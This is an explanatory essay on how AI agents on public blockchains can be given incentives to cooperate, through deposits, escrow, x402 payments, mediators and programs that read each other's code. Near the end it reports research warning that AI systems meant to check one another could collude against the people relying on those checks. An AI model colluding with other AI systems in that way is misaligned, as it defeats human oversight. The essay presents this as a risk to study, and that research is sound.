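# Economic incentives and secured cooperation among AI agents on public networks

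## AI agents, public networks and the problem of cooperation

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions with little or no human approval of each step. An agent that can make payments can buy data, rent computing power or sell its work to another agent over a public network. A public network is a shared ledger, usually a blockchain, that anyone can join, read and write to without permission. Bitcoin and Ethereum are the best-known examples. Two agents that meet on such a network may know nothing about each other, and neither can count on a court or a platform owner to enforce the other's promises. Economists and computer scientists have therefore looked for ways to give agents an incentive to cooperate, such as escrow, binding contracts, deposits, token rewards and records of past conduct. These methods all build on concepts from public ledgers and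 game theory.

### How an agent holds and moves money

A blockchain is a list of transactions that many computers keep in identical copies. The computers group new transactions into blocks, each carrying a cryptographic fingerprint of the one before it, so anyone who altered an old entry would have to redo every later block. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls such ledgers tamper resistant rather than the more usual "immutable", because a group with more than half of the block-making power can still replace recent entries. Block producers decide which transactions enter the ledger next, and in what order. On an open network, anyone may become a block producer by spending electricity or putting up money, and producers earn the network's own currency for blocks that follow the rules.

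An ordinary Ethereum account consists of two cryptographic keys. The private key signs transactions, and the public key yields the address where others send funds. According to the Ethereum project's guide *Ethereum accounts*, users hold private keys rather than cryptocurrency itself, which stays on the ledger. A wallet is the application through which a person or a program uses an account. Besides ether, Ethereum's own currency, an account can hold tokens, which are units of value tracked by a program on the ledger. A stablecoin is a token whose issuer tries to keep its price steady, most often at one US dollar, which makes it the obvious currency for an agent that has to compare prices.

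Smart contracts, which are programs stored on the network that can hold funds and move them by fixed rules, keep count of tokens. Nick Szabo described the idea in 1994, long before any blockchain could run one. The Ethereum project's *Introduction to smart contracts* compares a smart contract to a vending machine, which releases the chosen item only after receiving the right sum. It also gives an example of escrow, in which money stays locked until stated conditions hold. In that example, a contract keeps a sum for a child and releases it only after a certain date. Every computer that runs a contract must reach the same result, so the contract cannot look up outside information itself. It can check a date or a balance, but to check whether a parcel arrived it needs an oracle, a procedure that reports facts from outside the network.

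None of this requires a bank, which is why it suits software. A developer, or the agent's own code, generates a key pair, and someone sends stablecoins and a little ether for fees to the new address. The developer then gives the model a tool that turns a decision to pay into a signed transaction. The software broadcasts the transaction, a block producer includes it in a block, and the agent reads the outcome from the ledger.

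Controlling an agent's spending is harder, because anyone with the private key of an ordinary account, including a confused agent, can spend the whole balance. Developers therefore use smart accounts, which are smart contracts that can contain a spending limit or an expiry date for the agent's authority. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an agent's needs as a chain that starts with an identity, followed by permission to act within bounds, a way to express what it wants done, and finally an income. The technical standards for meeting these needs are new. Of the 13 Ethereum standards that the survey counts as written directly for AI, two had reached final status, though the survey notes that developers often use drafts before they are final.

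### Four obstacles and one aid

Cooperation is hard on public networks because anyone can join, identities are easy to create, no court enforces promises, and everyone can see what everyone else does.

Free entry is also the main attraction of public networks. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) bases much of its case for these networks on free entry, arguing that banks and card companies require documents a program cannot have, while a blockchain requires only a key pair. But nobody screens participants, so swindlers can join as easily as honest traders.

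Cheap identities make this worse. A new key-pair account is free. A smart account costs about 18 times the fee of a plain transfer, according to measurements cited by Xia and colleagues, but the fee is charged only once and nobody checks who pays it. One party can therefore pass for many by creating multiple identities, known as Sybil identities, or cheat under one address and return under another. In the essay *The Internet of Agents Part 2*, Crapis, a researcher who has worked on AI agents at the Ethereum Foundation, expects trust to be a far greater problem among artificial agents than among people, partly because many agents will be very short-lived.

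Courts are little help, because an address carries no name, a completed payment cannot be reversed, and nobody can sue a program. The one famous exception came in 2016, when an attacker took about 50 million dollars from the DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. A clear majority of the ether holders who voted agreed to adopt a new version of the ledger that returned the money. Two agents in a dispute over a bad translation cannot expect a whole network to step in this way.

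The visibility of public networks both helps and harms agents. An agent can inspect a contract's code before committing money, and anyone can audit past payments. But rivals can read the same records, and they can often see a transaction before it enters the ledger, which lets a quick observer trade ahead of it. Profit of this kind is called maximal extractable value (MEV).

One real aid against these four obstacles is the smart contract, code that moves money by fixed rules. In Xu's account, it serves as the agreement, the escrow agent and the court. The hiring agent deposits the payment, the working agent submits a cryptographic proof that it has finished, and the contract checks the proof and pays, so neither agent has to trust the other. This is a proposal, and it works as described only where such a proof exists. A program can prove that it ran a particular calculation, but it is much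 less clear what would prove that a market report is good.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two agents, A and B, each have an hour of computing time on a machine that the other needs more. The hour is worth 1 to the agent that has it and 2 to the other. They agree to swap. If both hand over their hour, each ends up with 2. If both keep it, each has 1. If only one hands it over, the agent that kept its own hour has both, worth 3 to it, and the other has nothing. An agent cooperates by handing over its hour and defects by keeping it, which benefits that agent but reduces the combined result.

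| A's payoff, then B's | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is better by 1 in both cases, so A does not need to guess what B will do, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, for a total of 2, when they would have got a total of 4 if both had cooperated. This outcome is an equilibrium because neither agent gains by changing its choice alone. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma, and it is the standard example of a social dilemma, in which each party gains by not cooperating although all do better if all cooperate.

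Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) point out in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that both players already know everything about the game. More talk or better information does not help, because the players lack a way to bind themselves.

Repeated dealings can partly replace a binding promise. Suppose that after every swap the two agents meet again with probability p, and that each stops cooperating for good once the other has cheated. Steady cooperation is then worth 2/(1 − p) to each on average. Cheating straight away brings 3 once and 1 in every later round, or 3 + p/(1 − p) on average. Cooperation is worth more whenever p is above one half, so two agents that will probably deal with each other again have a selfish reason to cooperate. That reason disappears if agents can easily create new identities, because a cheat can return under a new address, avoid the later rounds that bring only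 1, and collect 3 from each new partner willing to trust a stranger.

The remaining option is a commitment device, which makes a promise binding and lets others verify that it binds. The key promise is to cooperate if and only if the partner does. The partner then gets a payoff of 2 for cooperating or 1 for defecting.

### Three tests for secured cooperation

Getting well-behaved programs to cooperate once is a weak achievement on a network open to everyone. From here on, cooperation is "secured" if keeping the agreement is in each party's interest, if the agreement withstands bribes, false identities and manipulation, and if it does not harm outsiders.

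In the swap of computing time, suppose both agents first deposit 1.5 with a smart contract, which takes the deposit of any agent that defects. Defecting against a cooperative partner then yields 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, less than the 2 from cooperating. Against a partner that defects, defecting yields 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, less than the 0 from cooperating. Each agent therefore does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

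But the contract cannot detect whether the machine ran for an hour, so somebody has to report it. If A keeps its hour and pays the reporter 0.5 to certify that all went well, A also keeps its deposit and ends up with 2.5, compared with 2 if it had been honest. The agreement therefore fails the second test, even though the deposit was calculated correctly.

The third test concerns people who are not in the payoff table. Two sellers could use the same sort of deposit to bind each other to a high price. The contract would enforce that promise as firmly as any other, and their customers would pay more. Cooperation at the expense of people who did not agree to it is collusion. Dafoe and colleagues listed collusion, along with exclusion and coercion, among the possible harms of research on cooperation, so the concern also comes from within the field.

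### From cooperative AI to real money

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, written mostly by researchers at DeepMind and Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes a separate field for AI research that helps people and machines improve their joint welfare. It names four abilities that cooperation needs: understanding the other party, communicating with it, making commitments and building institutions. Its discussion of commitment covers reputation, delegation to a trusted planner, contracts and special hardware, and briefly mentions smart contracts as one way to bind agents "without requiring a central authority". *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) combines smart contracts and cooperative AI in a more formal setting, where agents reveal private information conditionally.

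*Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) posed the question in its present form. The six researchers worked at Flashbots, a company that studies and builds systems for ordering Ethereum transactions, at the Ethereum Foundation, at the investment firm Pantera Capital and at Imperial College London. They noticed that existing methods for cooperation took a lot for granted. Some methods let each agent read the other's source code or learning parameters. Others rely on a mediator, a third party, possibly a program, that chooses actions for the agents under rules known in advance. In a laboratory, the experimenter can ensure that the code shown is the real code and that the mediator is honest. Outside, a company may refuse to disclose its model's parameters, and a mediator that privately vouches for them has a commercial interest in doing so.

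Public networks had already run into these problems. For years, trading programs on them had been making binding commitments to one another against opponents who, by the paper's estimate, had millions to billions of dollars to gain. Sun and colleagues concluded that research on these networks could warn AI researchers which of their assumptions would break, and that the networks could be a place to test cooperation methods with real incentives. They argue from examples and call for experiments but report none, so the paper shows that the question is serious but doesn't answer it. The idea has since gained backing from the Ethereum Foundation, which in 2025 announced a team to promote Ethereum as a settlement and coordination layer for agents, according to DL News' *How Ethereum's AI push can counter 'menace' of tech giants*.

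### The case for ordinary institutions

A sceptic can accept this analysis of the dilemma and still ask why anyone should solve it with a blockchain, when societies have long had other ways to deal with it. Dafoe and colleagues themselves observe that government-backed money, credit cards and consumer protection law each remove some of the risk that a buyer will not pay or a seller will not deliver. An agent can use all of these through its owner. The company that runs it opens an account with a platform, accepts the terms, pays by card and answers in court if something goes wrong. Xu complains that every action of today's agents depends on a human intermediary who has the legal identity, the bank account or the keys, but this dependence helps creditors because it gives them somebody to sue.

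Yaga and colleagues describe permissioned networks, an alternative to using either an open blockchain or none. These networks admit only approved members, who know each other's identities. The operators can expel a member who cheats, and an injured party knows which court to go to. Even open networks are less anonymous than they seem, since investigators can ask a currency exchange for the records that connect an address to a person.

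Sun and colleagues reply that policy and regulation are "insufficient and too slow" where humans and algorithms interact, and they cite failures to govern financial trading and advertising auctions. They also distrust a single powerful central platform, citing the antitrust litigation over Google's ad auction. That litigation is also evidence against their view, because people with a grievance against Google were able to take it to court. Sun and colleagues also work for employers that build public networks or invest in them, which is a reason to want more evidence for their claim about regulation than failures in two areas.

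The argument from small payments is stronger. Xu puts the minimum fee for a card payment at about $0.30 plus a percentage, while an agent might pay $0.001 for one answer from a model, so the fee would be 300 times the price. But a platform can combine thousands of such calls into one monthly bill, as AI model providers commonly do. The problem remains only when the buyer has no account with the seller and does not expect to need one.

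Public networks are therefore useful in fewer cases than their advocates claim. They suit dealings between agents whose owners share no platform, live under different legal systems, or trade in sums too small to justify legal action. It is unclear how many agents actually operate there. Crapis argued in an essay that blockchains were the natural home for an economy of agents, but conceded ten months later that speculation was rampant and that the agents then appearing were mostly bots that ran outside the blockchain and used it for basic jobs such as launching a token or getting paid.

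## Payment and escrow between unknown agents

Agents that buy from strangers on public networks mostly pay through x402, a protocol that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in May 2025. It is named after HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required", which web servers had always been able to send but rarely did. The protocol attaches a payment to an ordinary web request, so the buyer doesn't need a card or an account with the seller. According to Grigera Naón's *Fortune* article *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (2026), x402 has had its own foundation since July 2026, with 40 members including Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google.

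### One x402 payment, step by step

Suppose an agent wants a weather forecast that a server sells for one cent. It first has to find a seller, usually in a catalogue that anyone can join, where a dishonest seller can already gain an advantage. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) reports tests in which one server with a specially written description received up to 71.8% of the agents' choices. Five listings from a single party (Sybil identities) received up to 60.2%.

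The agent then requests the forecast, and the server replies with code 402 and its terms. According to Cloudflare's *x402* documentation, the terms are the price, the accepted token, the network and the merchant's address. The seller can promise anything at this point, because the terms cover only the payment, not the quality of the forecast.

If the agent accepts, it signs a transfer of one cent, almost always in the dollar stablecoin USDC, and repeats the request with the signature attached. The signature fixes the recipient, the amount, an expiry time and a number that works only once, so the seller cannot take more than the agreed price. But it does not specify the item. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that a buyer could sign for one item and attach the signature to a request for another at the same price, unless the seller's software compared the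 two. A careless seller may also accept the same signature repeatedly. On one live service, Li and colleagues obtained 248 deliveries for a single payment.

The seller now has to verify the payment. It normally passes the signature to a facilitator, a service that checks the signature and the buyer's balance, then submits the transfer to the network and pays the network fee. A buyer can empty its account between the check and the transfer. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (2026) points out that some real servers release the goods after the check and others only after the transfer. A seller that delivers before the transfer may never be paid. In tests by Li and colleagues, up to 5.18% of such early deliveries went unpaid even with an honest facilitator, and all of them did with a dishonest one. Ling and colleagues therefore argue that a seller should start any costly work only once the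 network has confirmed or locked the payment.

A seller that waits for the transfer before delivering moves the risk to the buyer. Once it has the cent, which the buyer cannot take back, it can send an old forecast, an empty file or nothing. An outsider's interference can also make the buyer lose its money. On a test network, Li and colleagues submitted a buyer's signed payment before the facilitator could. The money moved, but the server treated the payment as failed and requested it again.

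### Whoever moves first is exposed

A lost cent hardly matters, so this example uses a larger purchase. A data file is worth 10 to the buyer, costs the seller 4 to produce and sells for 7. An honest exchange leaves each of them 3 better off.

| What happens | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the agreement | 3 | 3 |
| Buyer pays first, seller sends nothing | −7 | 7 |
| Seller delivers first, buyer does not pay | 10 | −4 |
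| No trade | 0 | 0 |

If the buyer pays first, the seller can gain 7 by sending nothing or 3 by producing the file. If the seller delivers first, the buyer can gain 10 by not paying or 3 by paying. Whichever agent has to go first can work this out and will refuse, so two strangers who care only about this one deal do not trade, and they miss out on a joint gain of 6.

Repeated dealings help, as they did in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a cheated party never trades with the cheat again. A seller that is paid in advance then does better by staying honest if the chance of another purchase is above about 57% (4/7). A buyer that receives the file in advance has more to gain by cheating, so the chance must be above 70% for honesty to be the better choice. Having the buyer pay first is therefore safer in this example, and x402's *Client / Server* documentation uses the same order. These thresholds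 are of little use if the cheat can return under a new address.

The two agents can also split the file into seven parts and trade each part for 1, so that the buyer never risks more than 1 at a time. Stripe and Tempo's Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), a rival to x402, makes this practical through sessions. According to the data company Dune, an agent approves a spending limit once and then streams many small payments under it, without a separate ledger transaction for each. Paying in parts suits computing time or a live data feed, but helps little with a file that is worthless until the last part arrives.

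### Escrow with deposits from both sides

With escrow, the buyer locks the payment of 7 in a smart contract, where the seller can see it but cannot take it. How well this protects each party depends on what makes the contract release the money.

Escrow works best when code can recognise the file being sold. For example, the file's original publisher may have posted its cryptographic fingerprint, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file. The buyer locks the price of 7 plus a deposit of 5 in a smart contract, and the seller locks a deposit of 5. If the buyer complains, the seller can submit the file to the contract, which computes its fingerprint and compares it with the published one. If they match, the contract pays the seller and takes the buyer's deposit. If the seller cannot produce the file, the contract refunds the buyer and takes the seller's deposit.

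A seller that sends nothing now ends up with −5 instead of 3. A buyer that receives the file and falsely complains ends up with 10 − 7 − 5 = −2 instead of 3. Both do better by being honest, even if they never meet again. The buyer's deposit matters more than the seller's. Without a deposit, the seller would still prefer the 3 from an honest sale to the 0 from sending nothing. But a buyer without a deposit could complain falsely at no cost and force the seller to pay a network fee and make the file public to prove its case.

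Most purchases, such as a new market report, have no fingerprint to compare, so the contract has to rely on the buyer's confirmation. Suppose the contract pays the seller and returns both deposits when the buyer confirms, and destroys all 17 if no confirmation arrives by a deadline. The buyer's payoffs are then as follows.

| What the buyer received | Buyer confirms | Buyer refuses |
|---|---|---|
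| A good report | 3 | −2 |
| A worthless report | −7 | −12 |

Confirming leaves the buyer 5 better off in both rows. The contract cannot check the report's quality, so it returns the buyer's deposit for confirming either a good report or a worthless one, and the buyer therefore confirms both. A seller that understands this sends a worthless report and earns 7 instead of 3. Removing the buyer's deposit doesn't solve the problem, because the buyer then gains nothing by telling the truth. Changing what happens at the deadline only changes who can cheat. If the contract pays the seller when the buyer is silent, the seller can send a worthless report and hope that nobody objects in time. If it refunds the buyer, the buyer can take a good report, say nothing and keep the full 10.

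A buyer can also threaten to withhold confirmation. Suppose it has received a good report and demands 3 back in a side payment before it will confirm. A seller that gives in ends up with 0. If the seller refuses and the buyer carries out the threat, the seller loses the price, its deposit and the cost of its work, and ends up with −9. The buyer would lose 5 by carrying out the threat, so a buyer that considers only this deal would be bluffing. But a program can follow a fixed rule never to confirm without a discount, and if it can prove this to sellers, they have reason to pay. A bigger deposit from the seller strengthens the buyer's threat, because the seller would give up almost 12 to avoid the loss, and 5 of that is its own deposit.

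The obvious remedy is for a third party to inspect the report and decide who forfeits a deposit, but someone must then ensure that the inspector is competent and does not take bribes.

### How much agents pay, and why the counts disagree

Grigera Naón reports that the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base by the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. Base is a low-fee network that Coinbase helped create. The security company OpenZeppelin (2026) cites an estimate by the trading firm Keyrock of over $73 million in 176 million transactions between May 2025 and April 2026, and attributes all of it to AI agents. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gives an adjusted volume of about $15.0 million since May 2025.

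Some of the difference comes from the choice of networks and tokens. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026), for example, counts only USDC on Base. The harder problem is that a payment record does not show whether an AI model decided to pay, or whether payer and seller are the same person. Hodge (2026) addressed both questions in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain intelligence firm TRM Labs. He started with $52.7 million in 198.9 million settlements on Base, Solana and Polygon. After he removed payments from an address to itself, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, $25.62 million remained.

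Hodge next looked for signs of an agent. His loose test accepted payers whose payments averaged under a dollar and varied in size. His strict test also required activity over several months, plus either an entry in a public register of agents or payments to more than one seller. Of the remaining money, 7.5% passed the loose test and 0.6% passed the strict one, or roughly $1.9 million and $154,000 over about sixteen months. He estimates that agents currently spend about $5,000 to $11,000 a month, which fits the strict test. He acknowledges that this may be too low, because an agent that buys the same service at the same price every day looks like a simple script. TRM sells compliance tools, and the article ends with a call for "agentic compliance", so the firm has little reason to make the market look small.

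In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026), Ling, Zhou and colleagues traced where the money on Base came from and where it went next. Their totals for the network over the same 280 days, from September 2025 to June 2026, depend heavily on the counting rule.

| Rule for counting USDC payments on Base | Total |
|---|---|
| Every transfer sent by an address that ever relayed a signed payment | $42.3 billion |
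| Every signed transfer of the type that x402 uses | $772.1 million |
| Only those that a known x402 facilitator relayed | $44.1 million |
| Only those that reached a seller in Coinbase's catalogue | $13.3 million |
| Only those from payers with no detected link to such a seller | $187,861 |

The $44.1 million consists of 136.7 million payments. Of these, 21.2% were fictitious and made up 54% of the value. In these payments, a wallet paid itself or the money went round a closed loop. Another 63.8% of the payments stayed within groups of wallets that mostly shared a source of funds. These are harder to judge, since a company that holds wallets for thousands of real customers would produce the same pattern. Ling and colleagues therefore give only a range for independent trade, from the $187,861 in the last row to $20.3 million. The low figure excludes every seller not listed in Coinbase's catalogue.

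Public rankings order services by their number of transactions, which gives operators an incentive to fake payments. Fake payments were also almost free, since facilitators pay the network fees. In one group, 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single address, which sent 98% of the money back to the wallet that had funded them. The net cost was $6,917. Ling and colleagues make no claim about the operators' motives.

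The first surge had a different cause. On 25 October 2025 a token called PING went on sale through x402, and the daily number of payments on Base jumped by about 1.46 million. Buyers paid to "mint" PING (receive newly created units of the token), not for data or computing time. These purchases are poor evidence that agents were hiring one another, but a filter for wash trades, in which someone trades with themselves to fake activity, would not necessarily remove them, because buyer and seller can be different parties. Hodge also describes the late-2025 volume as speculation, much of it consistent with minting meme tokens.

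In November, three wallets made 27.1 million payments to themselves and then stopped within two seconds of one another. The number of distinct payers fell from 175,234 in October to 14,581 in January, while payments per payer rose from 23 to 832. On 1 January 2026, the largest facilitator began charging a fee for each payment, and activity fell steeply the same day. Some of the big groups also shut down that month, so Ling and colleagues do not attribute the whole decline to the fee.

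These findings weaken the optimistic reading of the Chainalysis figures. Its total of 138 million is close to the raw 136.7 million that Ling and colleagues had counted by June, so it probably includes much of the same circular traffic. The total is also cumulative, so it cannot show that payments slowed to about 145,500 a day in the first half of 2026, a tenth or less of the peaks in November and December. Chainalysis does have other evidence of growth. The median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment dropped from 73 days to 18 minutes, and about 90% of qualifying active wallets received more money within 30 days. But both real agents and scripts that pass money in a circle would produce these patterns. In one group on Base, the money came back 16 seconds after it went out.

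### Settlement without delivery

Which safeguards are worth using depends on the size of the payment. More than 87% of the payments Chainalysis counted were for less than 10 cents. Settling one payment on Base cost about a quarter of a cent, based on Ling and colleagues' estimate of the network fees for all payments there. An escrow that needed three transactions would cost about three quarters of a cent, nearly the price of the weather forecast. For tiny purchases, it is cheaper to pay first, accept an occasional loss and stop buying from a seller that cheats. Escrow makes sense for the larger jobs that agents might one day give one another, but the quality of that work is also the hardest to check with code.

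x402 provides settlement, a public record that a sum moved irreversibly from one address to another. The record does not show whether anything was delivered, yet Dune's *Agentic payments* dataset labels every such transfer as commerce, with "high" confidence. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) lists what a market of agents needs besides payment, including proof that an owner authorised the purchase, evidence that the service arrived, a record of the seller's past conduct and a person who remains accountable. Seller ratings could supply part of the record of past conduct. For the other items, the parties need an agreement that covers more than the price.

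## Binding agreements through smart contracts

An agreement about conduct has to make an agent lose more than it gains by breaking a promise. In the swap of computing time from the first section, each agent ends up with 2 if both hand over their hour and with 1 if both keep it. If only one keeps its hour, that agent gets 3 and its partner gets nothing.

### A deposit for the injured party

Suppose A and B each lock a deposit d in a smart contract. The contract takes effect only when both have signed and paid in, and it refunds a lone signer after a deadline. This refund makes it safe to sign first, which one agent always has to do on a ledger. After the swap, the contract returns an agent's deposit if that agent handed over its hour, and otherwise gives the deposit to the other agent. If both keep their hour, each receives the other's deposit, so the transfers cancel out.

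| A's payoff, then B's | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | d, 3 − d |
| A defects | 3 − d, d | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − d by defecting, where d is the deposit. If B defects, A gets d by cooperating and 1 by defecting. In both cases, A does better by cooperating when d is above 1, and the same holds for B. With a deposit of 1.5, A gets 0.5 more by cooperating in either case.

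The deposit only has to exceed what an agent gains by cheating, however much the deal is worth. An agent that keeps its hour gains exactly 1, whatever its partner does, so a deposit slightly above 1 would be enough even if the hour were worth 100 to the receiver.

A deposit d above 2 is harmful because A then earns more when B defects than when B cooperates. This gives A a reason to make B fail, for instance by blocking the connection to B's machine. Deposits between 1 and 2 avoid this problem, but A would still gain d by getting the contract to record an honest B as having defected, and this incentive grows with the deposit.

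### Handing the choice to a mediator

A mediator removes the chance to cheat instead of penalising it. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) restates the standard definition by the game theorists Monderer and Tennenholtz. Under this definition, each agent may send the mediator a message or stay out. The mediator then acts for those who sent one, following a plan that covers every possible group of participants.

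For the swap, the plan can be very short. If both agents delegate, the mediator cooperates for both. If only one delegates, the mediator defects on its behalf. These are A's payoffs:

| A's choice | B delegates | B stays out and cooperates | B stays out and defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Stay out and cooperate | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Stay out and defect | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than any other choice. It gives the same payoff as defection when B stays out and 1 more when B delegates too. Neither agent risks any money, but the mediator must be able to carry out the chosen action. A smart contract can do this with tokens the agents have placed under its control. To mediate the swap of computing time, it would also need control over access to both machines.

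In the swap, carrying out the threat against a lone outsider does not hurt the party who delegated, because defection is the best reply to a defector anyway. In larger groups, it can hurt those who delegated. McAleer, Lanier and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator*, illustrate this with a choice of restaurants. If one person does not delegate, a punishing mediator sends everyone else to that person's restaurant, and they all suffer from the crowding.

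Suppose ten agents can each spend 1 on a shared dataset, and each contribution is worth 0.5 to every member. If all contribute, each ends up with 5 − 1 = 4. If one refuses and the other nine contribute, the refuser gets 4.5 and the others get 3.5 each. A mediator that responds by cancelling all nine contributions leaves everyone with 0, so the nine lose 31.5 in total. Cancelling only two would be enough to deter refusal, because the refuser would then get 3.5 instead of the 4 from taking part, and the nine would lose only 7 in total. A program carries out whichever threat its developer wrote, even if the missing agent only crashed.

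McAleer and colleagues' Pareto mediator, by contrast, changes the delegators' actions only when this leaves none of them worse off. In the dataset example, this rule protects the nine delegators from losses, but it also lets the refuser keep its 4.5, so an agent gains by refusing.

A plan that deters each agent from leaving alone may still fail when several leave together. Monderer and Tennenholtz were mainly interested in equilibria that also withstand group departures. Ivanov and colleagues note that such equilibria are hard to find by machine learning, because the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents can form 1,013 groups of two or more.

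### Agents that read each other's code

An agent can also bind itself by committing to a program that reads the other agent's program before it acts. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, started from the fact that a computer can both run a program and compare it, as a file, with other files. In his example, which is similar to the swap, two programmers each decide whether to open their private disk space to public use. Each submits a program to a shared computer, and the program can consist of a single rule to cooperate if the other program is identical to it and defect otherwise.

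If agents A and B both submit a program that cooperates when the other's text matches its own and defects otherwise, both cooperate and each receives 2. If A submits anything else, B's program defects and A receives at most 1. Neither agent gains by changing its program alone, so the pair is an equilibrium, which Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. The agents do not need a deposit or any expectation of interacting again.

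His general theorem covers any game with finitely many actions. Each player has a floor, the payoff below which the others cannot push it. Any outcome that the players can produce by their own choices, and that gives each at least its floor, is the result of some program equilibrium. The floor in the swap is 1, since an agent can always keep its hour, so the theorem also covers unequal agreements. If A always cooperates and B cooperates only 60% of the time, A averages 1.2 and B averages 2.4. Programs that carry out this split with each other and defect against any other program are also in equilibrium. Commitment can therefore enforce unfair agreements, and an agent that commits first can use this to its advantage.

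Comparing program texts is fragile because an extra space in one program makes both agents defect, and independent developers will hardly ever write identical code. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) analyses a remedy in which each program runs the other instead of comparing texts. The program cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%. Otherwise it simulates its opponent and cooperates only if the simulated opponent does. Two such programs simulate each other in a chain that is 20 programs long on average. The last one cooperates outright, so all the programs before it cooperate too. An opponent that always defects in the swap gets 3 about 5% of the time and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.1, so it would do better to cooperate and get 2. The method assumes that a program cannot tell a simulation from the real game.

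With three agents, each simulation has to simulate two others, so the simulations multiply instead of coming to an end. DiGiovanni and Clifton found a way to make the programs finish, even when one agent has to learn another's private information before it can cooperate.

Another remedy, described in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026), is a program that defects unless it finds a proof, within a length limit, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Earlier work by Critch and colleagues showed that two copies of this program cooperate if the limit is large enough, even though each needs a proof about the other. The argument uses Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a proof of mutual cooperation existed, both programs would find it and cooperate. Under the theorem's conditions, proving this conditional is enough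 to prove that both cooperate. The program never cooperates with a defector, but it can cooperate with a partner whose code is quite different from its own.

Real agents usually have only partial knowledge of each other's code. In Duclaux and colleagues' experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, greater transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium, and populations of programs also moved towards more cooperation. The researchers regard this as a warning because their players represent AI systems that are supposed to check one another, and cooperation between those systems would be collusion against the people relying on the checks.

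### Proof without disclosure

Reading an agent's code is useful only if that code is what runs. A program stored on a public network meets this condition because all the computers on the network run the stored version. But an AI model normally runs on a company's own server, and the company could publish one program and run another. It may also refuse to publish anything, because the model may be its main asset and a rival with a copy could run it thousands of times to find the lowest price it would accept.

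Cryptography can in principle prove which program ran without revealing the program. The company running the agent first publishes a fingerprint of the model's parameters, which reveals nothing useful about them. The fingerprint should also cover the agent's standing instructions, since the same model can behave very differently under different instructions. When the agent acts, the server produces a zero-knowledge proof, a short piece of data showing that a program with this fingerprint turned a given input into a given output. A smart contract can check the proof before returning a deposit.

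Proofs of this kind took a lot of computation in 2023. Sun and colleagues reported that they worked for models the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with an overhead of 10 to 20 times the normal running time. Most deployed systems therefore trusted claims, watched for violations and penalised them. This approach fails when cheating occasionally brings in far more than usual. A deposit of 1.5 deters an agent that can gain 1, but not one that can suddenly gain 1,000. Sun and colleagues mention losses of $20 million from an imbalance of this kind.

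Proving which program ran also doesn't prove that it will keep its promises. A partner needs to know in advance how the hidden model will respond, and the proof covers only one past output. Proving that a large model cooperates in every relevant situation would be far harder. A more practical design keeps the model private and puts the promise into a small public program, in effect a smart contract, that controls the money or the machine. The model decides whether to enter the agreement, and the public program carries it out. Two agents can confirm that they use the same public program by comparing fingerprints.

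### What contracts and mediators can achieve in general

The swap is one game with convenient numbers, but *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states a theorem that covers every game in which the players choose once, at the same time, from a finite list of actions. Suppose some combination of actions would make every player better off than an equilibrium of the game does. Then the players can obtain that combination's payoffs in equilibrium with a mediator, or with contracts that move money between them depending on their actions. The result also holds for repeated play and some reputation systems if further rounds are likely enough.

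The equilibrium in the theorem is subgame perfect, meaning that no player gains by departing from the plan at any stage, even after somebody else has departed from it. This rules out threats of punishment that an agent would never choose to carry out, which a weaker definition would allow. In the proof, the players propose a contract or mediator, approve it and then play the better combination. If anyone departs from this, all punish the departure by returning to the original equilibrium. Nobody gains by refusing to carry out the punishment, because it is already an equilibrium.

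One of *CoopEval*'s other games shows how a contract works outside the prisoner's dilemma. One agent can invest in another, which can share the returns or keep them. If the investor invests and the partner shares, each gets 10. If the partner keeps everything, it gets 20 and the investor gets nothing. The investor expects this and does not invest, so each gets 4. Only the partner needs to lock a deposit to change this outcome. If the contract transfers slightly more than 10 from the deposit to the investor whenever the partner keeps the returns, the partner does better to share, and the investor does better to invest.

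The theorem guarantees that a good equilibrium exists, but agents may not reach it. Tewolde and colleagues point out that it is still an equilibrium for all agents to defect and reject any contract. If B never signs, A gains nothing by signing.

How much this matters depends on the cost of trying. Suppose signing the deposit contract for the swap costs a network fee of 0.01. If A signs, it gets about 2 if B also signs and about 1 if B does not. If A refuses, it gets 1 for certain. A should therefore sign if it thinks the chance of B signing is above 1%. This is a much easier problem than the original dilemma, where A did better by defecting even if it was certain that B would cooperate. The problem gets harder when the agents must first find each other and work out terms. Tewolde and colleagues call the design of a good contract or mediator arguably the critical task, and the theorem does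 not provide that design.
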